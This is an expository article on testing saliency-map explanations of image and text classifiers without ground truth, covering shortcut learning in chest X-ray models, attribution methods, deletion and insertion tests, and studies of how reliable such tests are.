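# Testing explanations of a model's decisions without ground truth: perturbation and sensitivity tests on trained models

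## What saliency maps claim and how such claims can be tested

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input and returns an account of why the model gave its output. The most common kind of account gives each feature of the input an attribution, a number meant to measure how much that feature mattered. In an image the features are the pixels, and a saliency map shows their attributions as a heatmap laid over the picture. Developers use saliency maps to look for faults in image classifiers, and in some medical studies radiologists see them next to the model's score.

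Researchers usually lack ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which features the model used, so they test a saliency map indirectly. They change the input, the model's weights or its training data, and measure whether the model responds as it should if the map is right.

### A heatmap over the lungs

Chest X-rays often show a small metal token in one corner, placed by the technician to mark the patient's left or right side. Hospitals use different tokens, so the token can also identify the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients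 by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test images. (AUC is the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) The network trained on images from both systems reached 0.931 on the same test, but only 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana.

The network may have partly recognised the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to name the hospital, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens.

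A doctor who sees warm colours over the lungs in a heatmap for the pneumonia network can't conclude that the network relied on signs of disease. It may have used traces of the hospital, of which the token was only the most visible. When Zech and colleagues divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid, on average 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning or image compression could leave such traces everywhere, including inside the lungs. A network that used lung pixels to identify the hospital would also produce a heatmap with warm colours over the lungs.

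Some published work does make this mistaken inference. *Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning* presents heatmaps centred mostly on the lungs and concludes that marks outside the lungs "are not decisive factors" in the decision. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* shows that such a conclusion can depend on the explanation method. For one classifier, a coarse method consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, but a finer method also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations on the film.

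### Faithfulness, plausibility and claims about the world

The doctor's approval measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a person expects or finds convincing. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the model does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons the model didn't use. For the X-ray network, the most useful map might well be one that highlights the token, even though a doctor would find it implausible.

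Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Human annotations can't settle it either. Researchers often score highlights in a text by how closely they resemble highlights that people have marked, but *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) classes this as a measure of plausibility. Such scoring gives a faithful explanation low marks whenever the model is wrong for a strange reason. In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) object to a related shortcut, in which testers paste an irrelevant object into an image and expect its pixels to get zero attribution, because it assumes the network has not learned to use the object.

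A faithful explanation can still be a poor guide to disease. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, describes its heatmap as showing the area "used by the model to produce the given output". This is a causal claim about the model, and it could be true even if a shadow in that area does not indicate illness. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that no standard attribution method yields causal effects on the world without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. The model is much easier to experiment on, because a tester can feed it any image, including one in which only the token has changed.

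### Evaluation with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations of explanations by who takes part and what they do. Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation, or saying what would have to be different to change the output. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and scores the explanation on a formal property used as a proxy for quality. Tests that alter an input or a model and measure the response are functionally grounded.

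Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that choosing the formal property was the hard part, and that evaluations based on one were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question. That makes sense if the goal is to help people, but less so if the goal is faithfulness, as a counterexample from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. Their system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model. User studies can show that an explanation is useful, but faithfulness needs a separate test.

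Much of the field has used neither. Of roughly 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods, one in seven ran a user study and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, according to a count cited in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025).

### The explanation methods

Here $f(x)$ is the model's score for the class in question, $x_i$ is feature $i$ of the input, and $\phi_i$ is that feature's attribution. Several methods also need a reference input $x'$, which stands for the absence of the features.

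The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's own value, so that a feature with value zero gets no credit:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the real one, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

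$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients and suggests a black image as the reference for image networks. For an input $x$ and reference $x'$, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

The simplest model for comparing the three is $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ everywhere, so the average gradient is also $(w_1, w_2)$, and integrated gradients gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$.

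| Method | Attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | With $w = (3, 1)$ and $x = (1, 10)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 3 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ | 3 and 10 |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ | 3 and 10 |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 10) | $w_1x_1$ and $w_2(x_2 - 10)$ | 3 and 0 |

The gradient ranks the first feature higher because it has a larger effect per unit. Gradient times input ranks the second higher because its value is large enough to outweigh its smaller effect per unit. Integrated gradients can give either order, depending on the reference input. All three calculations are correct, but they give different rankings because the question "How much did this feature matter?" is too vague to have one answer, even for a model this simple.

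Guided backpropagation alters the way software computes a gradient. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal from the output back through the layers, and at a ReLU (a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) it blocks the signal wherever the unit was inactive. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal. With $a_i$ for the unit's input and $R_i$ for the signal that arrives from the layer above, the signal it passes down is

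$$R_i^{\text{down}} = \mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_i > 0]\;R_i$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The pictures are crisp, but the result is no longer the gradient of the model.

GradCAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of coarse feature maps $A^k$. It weights each map by the average gradient of the score with respect to that map, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part:

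$$\text{map} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in a map. Software then enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image, which is why GradCAM maps show soft blobs.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the input with random noise $\epsilon_n$ added, to remove speckle (some versions average absolute values instead):

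$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}$$

Occlusion needs no gradient. It covers a patch $p$ of the input with reference values and records how far the score falls:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ replaced})$$

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) switches random groups of features off, records the model's scores on the altered copies, and fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, to those scores. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions:

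$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The string of zeros and ones $z$ records which features are on in the copy $x_z$, the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated models.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, notes how much the score changes when feature $i$ arrives, and averages over all possible orders of arrival:

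$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the features in $S$ are present. Computing the sum exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, so software approximates it above about 20 features.

On the linear model, occlusion and SHAP agree with integrated gradients if all three use the same reference. They can give different results when features interact. Take $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the score is 1. With a reference of (0, 0), occlusion gives each feature 1, since removing either one reduces the score to 0. Integrated gradients and SHAP split the score and give each feature ½. Sarpong and Commey point out that a reference of (1, 0) changes the integrated gradients to 0 and 1. Methods also disagree in practice. Rawal and colleagues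 explained one diabetes prediction with four methods, and body-mass index counted towards diabetes according to integrated gradients and against it according to SHAP.

### What a tester can change

A sensitivity analysis changes one part of a system and measures how an output responds. An intervention deliberately changes one variable while holding the others fixed, whereas a correlation is only observed. X-rays with a Mount Sinai token would get higher pneumonia scores on average even from a network that looked only at diseased tissue, because pneumonia was more common among Mount Sinai patients. Testing whether the token itself has an effect requires changing it while keeping the rest of the X-ray the same.

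DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran such a test on a COVID-19 classifier. Their saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs and often highlighted the left–right markers on the X-rays. They swapped the markers between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, so the odds fell by a factor of about 280 and rose by a factor of about a million.

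Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's output, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped 1,000 randomly placed patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that no random swap lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and that only four raised the negative image's score by more. This is strong evidence that the marker mattered for these two images. The swaps did not test the rest of the map, including the warm areas over the lungs.

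The input is the easiest thing to change, and newer tools can change it more realistically. *RoentMod* describes a generator that adds signs of disease to real, healthy X-rays so that testers can measure how a classifier's predictions change. Readers first discarded unrealistic synthetic images. This matters because a model may behave arbitrarily on off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training data.

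A tester can also change the weights, for example by replacing them with random numbers and checking whether the map changes too. A third option is to change the training data. Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, which differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the figures were 0.899 and 0.641. The network made more use of the difference between hospitals when it was a better predictor of pneumonia. Other researchers plant a watermark in the training data, so that they know what the model must have learned to use. If the model acts in an environment, such as a video game, a tester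 can alter the state of the game and let the picture change accordingly.

### Why a gradient may miss the question

Most explanation methods are themselves sensitivity analyses. Occlusion plainly is one, and so is the gradient, which is the change in the score divided by the change in the feature, as the change in the feature shrinks to nothing:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{h\to 0}\frac{f(x \text{ with } x_i + h) - f(x)}{h}$$

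A correctly computed gradient is necessarily accurate about how tiny changes to single pixels affect the score, but users rarely want to know about tiny changes. A radiologist who suspects that the token affected the score wants to know what the score would have been without it. Removing the token would be a large change to many pixels at once.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the gap with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ raises the score from 0 to 0.993, so the feature accounts for practically all of it. But the curve is nearly flat at $x = 1$, where the gradient is $5e^{-5}$, about 0.034, so a gradient saliency map would show the feature as nearly irrelevant. A network that assigns its answer a probability close to 1 can behave the same way, because slightly weakening a token barely changes that probability. Integrated gradients recovers the full 0.993 here by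 averaging the gradients along the path from 0 to 1. For an image, though, the path from a black reference runs through darkened copies of the picture that may never have appeared in the network's training data, and the method gives the gradients there the same weight as any others.

### Failing a test and passing one

Each test checks for a measurable result that must follow if the explanation is correct and certain background assumptions hold. In a survey of work on language, Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions. The first is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain them alike. The second is that when a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, it does so for similar reasons, so explanations should change little when the input and output change little. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than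 others and contribute independently, so erasing the parts with the highest attributions should change the decision.

One clear failure is enough to show that either the explanation or an assumption behind the test is wrong. For example, two X-ray networks could give the same diagnoses on every available image even though one uses the token and the other uses traces of compression, so faithful maps of the two should differ. Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse the assumption that inputs contribute independently, which fails even for $f = x_1x_2$. A tester therefore has to show that the assumption was reasonable for that model before blaming the explanation.

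A pass is weaker evidence because wrong explanations can also pass. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* reports that its saliency maps changed when the researchers randomised part of the model, but calls this result "a weak guarantee". It showed that the maps depended on the trained model, but not that they were accurate. A pass is stronger evidence when a wrong explanation would be unlikely to pass. Researchers can check this with a control ranking, which orders the features without using the model, either at random or with an edge detector. If the control also passes, the test has not shown that the explanation contains any information about the model.

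Rawal and colleagues object that many explanation methods perturb features and record the response, and many tests do the same, so a high score may only show that the method and the test share a definition of importance. The objection is strongest when both use the same perturbation. For example, occlusion with grey patches should do well on a test that covers pixels with grey, regardless of whether it answers the user's question. The objection is weaker against DeGrave and colleagues' test, which swapped one real marker for another and addressed a question that a radiologist would ask.

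An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a determined tester will always find some input on which it misleads. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

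## Removing the features a map marks as important

If the pixels with the highest attributions produced a model's answer, removing them should change the answer more than removing other pixels. The deletion test measures this on the trained model without retraining it. Researchers still use it widely. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a method related to GradCAM, reports deletion scores as evidence of faithfulness, with the caveat that the altered images are unlike any the model was trained on.

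### The procedure

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the test for colour images. The tester does the following:

1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by attribution.
2. Replace the top region with uninformative values and record the model's score for the original class.
3. Replace the next region as well, record the score again, and continue for $L$ steps.
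4. Average the fall in the score over all the steps and all the images.

With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ replacements and angle brackets for the average over images, the result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

A higher number means the score fell faster. Samek and colleagues used blocks of 9 × 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image, and filled them with random colours. They replaced the first 100 blocks, repeated this ten times to even out the randomness, and did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections. They also replaced blocks in random order, because damage to any 100 blocks may lower the score somewhat.

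Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which the same researchers had helped to develop, did best on all three collections. It passes the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant. Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, came second and clearly beat random order. The size of the gradient did worst, and on the SUN397 collection it scored below random order. Samek and colleagues point out that the classifier had been trained on a different collection, so its gradients on SUN397 images came from a region where training had not shaped the function properly. They add that the gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, whereas the test wipes out whole blocks.

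### A worked example

Take $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ at the point (1, 1, 1), where the score is 6, and remove features by setting them to 0.

| Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Fall from 6 | Mean fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ (correct) | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 0, 3, 5, 6 | 3.5 |
| Random, on average | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 3.0 |
| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ (reverse) | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 3, 6 | 2.5 |

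Every order starts at 6 and ends at 0, so only the steps in between can separate a good ranking from a bad one. Random orders achieve a mean fall of 3.0 on average, so a map with that score does no better than chance. The score also depends only on the order of the attributions. A map with the values 100, 2 and 1 would get the same 3.5 as one with the correct values of 3, 2 and 1, although its heatmap would suggest that $x_1$ accounted for nearly all of the output.

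### Deletion and insertion curves

The best-known version of the test is in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). They plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under this deletion curve, where a smaller area is better. They also plot an insertion curve, starting from an image with the details removed and restoring the original pixels in order of attribution. This curve should rise quickly if the map is right.

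In the linear example, insertion adds no information beyond deletion, because the score after inserting any set of features and the score after removing that set add up to 6. For instance, inserting only $x_1$ gives 3, and removing only $x_1$ leaves 3. The best ranking can differ between the two curves only if features interact or if the tester uses different replacements for insertion and deletion, as Petsiuk and colleagues did.

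Their paper also introduced an explanation method, RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation). It darkens random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the model's average score over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. Petsiuk and colleagues compared it with other methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. These are the results for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier:

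| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| GradCAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE scored best on both measures, but the comparison has no control ranking, so it's hard to judge how good any of the scores are. Some of RISE's lead may come from building its maps with images whose pixels are darkened to zero, because the deletion test also sets pixels to zero.

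### What should replace a removed feature

The test must replace a removed feature with something that makes it absent, but pixels have no natural "off" state. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that pasting an oval piece of a photograph onto a plain canvas can make a classifier label the image "balloon". They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained. They said they wanted deletion to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, but a replacement chosen for that purpose may lower the score by confusing the model as well as by hiding information.

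Even a blank image can carry information for a classifier. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on images made up only of the replacement. If the replacement carried no information, the model should have rated every class about equally likely. For most of the replacements tested, it confidently predicted particular classes.

These altered images are off-distribution inputs, and critics often object that a tester can't tell whether the score fell because information was missing or because the image looked strange. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) say this objection needs a better argument. They say the cause is clear for one fixed model, because the tester replaced some features and the output changed as a result.

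Their own objection rests on people's expectation that an attribution reflects what the model learned from data. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester removes a word by replacing it with a special blank token. The model never saw the blank during this training, so its output for the blank depends largely on accidents such as the random initial weights. If one model happens to give the blank a 90% chance of being positive, removing the word "wonderful" will hardly change its output. If another happens to give it 10%, the same removal will change the output greatly, even if both models learned exactly the same thing about "wonderful".

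Hase and colleagues then measured how much the replacement matters for text. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models, on two classification tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and compared five ways of removing them. Accuracy fell least when they used the blank token or made the model's attention mechanism skip the missing words. Replacing words with a vector of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more. Averaging the model's predictions over plausible substitute words did even worse, regularly by more than 10 points. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs were further from the training distribution. This is doubtful for the substitute words, because a fluent sentence with the wrong words can mislead a model even if it resembles the training data.

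The choice of replacement can also determine which explanation method scores best. In the previous section's linear model, changing the reference input from (0, 0) to (0, 10) reversed integrated gradients' ranking of the features. Using those two references as replacement values also reverses which ranking gets the best deletion score. Picard and colleagues proved that the best-scoring methods for linear models depend on the replacement. With zero as the replacement, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best deletion scores. If the tester adds uniform noise to the features, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best, because the noise shifts every feature by the same amount on average and only the weights matter.

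Picard and colleagues found the same instability in ResNet50 when they tested more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images. Their replacements for the deleted pixels included noise, single values, local averages and versions of the image with part of its frequency spectrum removed. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement used.

Insertion gave much steadier rankings, but about 80% of its score came from steps at which the image was far from the training distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to the original. Insertion seems to reward whichever map brings the image back toward the training distribution fastest. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason, since deletion's early steps test the model on images close to the one the map is supposed to explain.

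There is still no standard protocol. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time with those from a heavily blurred copy of the image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) fills gaps with the average colour, removes the least important pixels first, stops at 90% and uses only images that the model classified correctly. In this second test a high area is good, because the score should stay high when unimportant pixels are removed. Numbers from these papers can't be compared with each other or with those from RISE.

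### Features that can stand in for one another

Removing features one at a time also gives misleading results when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a model computes $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which acts as a logical OR when the inputs are 0 or 1, and ignores a third input. When all three inputs are 1, the score is 1. Removing $x_1$ alone leaves the score at 1 because $x_2$ is still 1, and vice versa. Occlusion therefore gives all three features an attribution of 0.

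| Order | Scores during deletion | Mean fall | Scores during insertion | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

In the lower two rows, deletion gives the same result for a ranking that starts with a feature the model uses and one that starts with the feature it ignores. Insertion separates these two rankings, but it gives the highest score to a ranking that puts $x_2$ last. Running both tests helps here, although a tester could not infer what the model is doing from either result alone.

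The X-ray network that recognised hospitals is a realistic case, because most parts of an NIH image were each enough for it to identify the hospital. A tester would have to cover nearly all of those parts to prevent this. Even a perfect map would get a poor deletion score, and covering only the metal token might suggest that the token was irrelevant.

An AND, such as $f = x_1x_2$, causes the opposite problem. Once either feature is deleted, deleting the other has no further effect.

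### Patch size and the shape of the curve

The size of the removed pieces also affects the scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* varied the grid on which its method computes attributions and found that deletion scores improved with a finer grid and insertion scores with a coarser one. A sharp map helps deletion by ranking the most damaging pixels first, while a spread-out map helps insertion by restoring more of the surrounding context early.

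The effect of the fill colour also depends on patch size. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) covered segments of images in eight ways and found that painting each segment in its own average colour hid less from the model than painting them all the same colour. The difference grew as the segments became smaller. A small segment is often nearly uniform, so painting it in its average colour barely changes it.

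The area under a curve does not show the curve's shape. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled in removed pixels from their surroundings and found that the curve for integrated gradients fell by far the fastest at first, then levelled off. The review connects this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that trick a model. Occlusion and LRP did not have this problem. A method can apparently find the few pixels where the model is most fragile without finding the rest of what the model relied on. A tester who stops removing pixels early would rate such a method much more highly than a tester who continues.

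Removing pixels in a random order helps show how much of the fall in a model's score comes from damage to the image alone. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included a random ranking in a comparison of standard methods and concluded that the score falls both because information is lost and because isolated pixels are missing.

### Is the test just another attribution method?

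Removing a single feature and recording the fall in the model's score is itself an attribution method, called occlusion. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue from this that the deletion test compares one attribution method with another and does not measure faithfulness. To show the consequences, they tried to make each of three methods rank first.

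The model was a BERT classifier that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Leave-one-out, the text version of occlusion, deletes one word at a time. Marg averages the model's output over likely substitutes for a word. HEDGE scores a phrase after blanking out the rest of the sentence. Ju and colleagues scored each method by deleting the words it rated important, by replacing those words with likely substitutes, and by blanking out the words it rated unimportant. Higher scores are better in every column.

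| Method | Important words deleted | Important words substituted | Unimportant words blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scored best on the test that most resembled its own procedure. These scores support the objection by Rawal and colleagues that a method and a test may simply share a definition of importance.

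Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to rank attribution methods, but this goes too far when the user's question already determines what change to test. If an editor wants to know what would happen if certain words were cut, deletion is the right change, and a method that predicts its effect well should score well. Their conclusion is much more convincing when a paper chooses a replacement for the removed features without giving a reason and then declares one method the best. It applies especially to *Learn to Rank* (2026), which trains an explanation method directly to get good deletion and insertion scores. Those scores show that the training worked, but they are no longer independent evidence of faithfulness.

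### How far the scores agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychological testing. A psychologist without a true measure of anxiety can still check whether different raters and questionnaires give consistent results. They treated each image as a rater that ranks explanation methods, and checked whether the rankings were consistent across images.

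They used one network, which classified the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection with 86% accuracy, and all 10,000 test images. The explanation methods were the gradient's size, gradient times input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. An edge detector and 100 random orders served as control rankings. They removed up to 100 single pixels, either most important first or least important first, and replaced them with the average colour or with random colours. They also computed a score that reads the sizes of the attributions, namely the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the fall in output when that pixel alone changes. (In the worked example above, the values 3, 2 and 1 would give a correlation of 1, and the values 100, 2 and 1 would give 0.87.)

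When the most important pixels were removed first, the best method depended on what replaced them. Gradient times input did best with the average colour, and SHAP did best with random colours. Removing the least important pixels first reversed the ranking, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best, SHAP third and gradient times input last.

The edge detector is a control that ignores the model, so it should not have scored best. Tomsett and colleagues think it did because it gives low values to large areas of plain colour, such as sky, and repainting these in an average colour removes little that the network uses. Negative attributions also contributed. SHAP and gradient times input give negative values to some pixels that count against the answer, and the test removed these pixels first. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing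 evidence against the answer could hardly raise the score on those images. Among the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80%, both methods did better than random.

To measure agreement between images, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random rankings give 0. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the test was 0.48, and this was partly because most images agreed in ranking the edge detector low. Without the edge detector the highest value was 0.37, and with random colours and the most important pixels first it was at most 0.13.

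Different scores also agreed poorly on the same maps. Across images, the correlation between deletion scores using average colours and those using random colours ranged from 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the explanation method. The correlation between the deletion score and the single-pixel score ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient.

With 10,000 images, the average score of each method was very precise even though scores for individual images varied widely. The average can help a developer choose a method for general use, but it is of very little use to a radiologist looking at one heatmap, because the method with the best average may be among the worst on that image. Tomsett and colleagues warn that their results come from one network and one image collection and may not hold for others. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) uses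 the same statistic and tries to raise the agreement by changing how the classifier is trained.

### Testing the tests

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces a more general check called MetaQuantus. It tests how faithfulness scores respond to known amounts of noise in the image or the model's weights, since there is no ground truth to check the scores against. Noise too faint to alter the prediction should leave the scores, and the ranking of explanation methods, almost unchanged, while noise strong enough to change the prediction should make the scores clearly worse. MetaQuantus combines the results for both kinds of noise, on images and on weights, into a number from 0 to 1.

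Hedström and colleagues applied this check to ten measures of explanation quality. On ImageNet, a version of the deletion test called pixel-flipping had the highest average score, 0.698, slightly above a test that randomises the model's weights. Another faithfulness measure, based on the correlation between attributions and changes in the output, had the lowest, 0.480, so measures with the same stated purpose can evidently differ a great deal in quality.

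In one component of the low result, the correlation measure's ranking of explanation methods was about as stable as a random one. Under faint noise, it kept methods in the same rank only 34% of the time when the noise was in the image and 33% when it was in the weights. Randomly shuffling the three methods compared would leave each in its old place a third of the time. Pixel-flipping kept 71% and 72% of the ranks, respectively.

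Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable measure need not be a valid one. In their results, a complexity measure, which looks only at how spread out a map is, gave the same ranking 100% of the time under faint noise, even though it does not test whether the map matches the model.

### A breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examined the effects of such choices in a medical setting. The study used a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The dataset contained 1,022 scans, with 116 in the test set. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch's representation draws on the others. A tester can therefore leave a patch out of the attention calculation instead of painting over it.

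Poolpol and colleagues tested seven explanation methods with this attention masking and with three kinds of painted patch. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for three of the methods and for random order, where lower values are better.

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
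| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights across layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of GradCAM.)

With black patches, GradCAM beat random order by only 0.008, well within the uncertainty, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, GradCAM's lead was 0.176 and all the methods looked useful. The "black" value was far outside the range of brightness in the test scans. Random order with black patches scored 0.355, close to the one third a model would give each of three equally likely classes, so a few black patches anywhere were probably enough to ruin the prediction. Someone who used only black patches might have concluded that GradCAM's maps contained almost no information about this model.

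The change in first place is weaker evidence. Gradient attention rollout ranked first with black patches, GradCAM ranked first with white and darkest-value patches, and the two tied with attention masking. Their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the study can't establish which is better. Gradient attention rollout also had the lower area over the first 30% of removals, again by a small margin.

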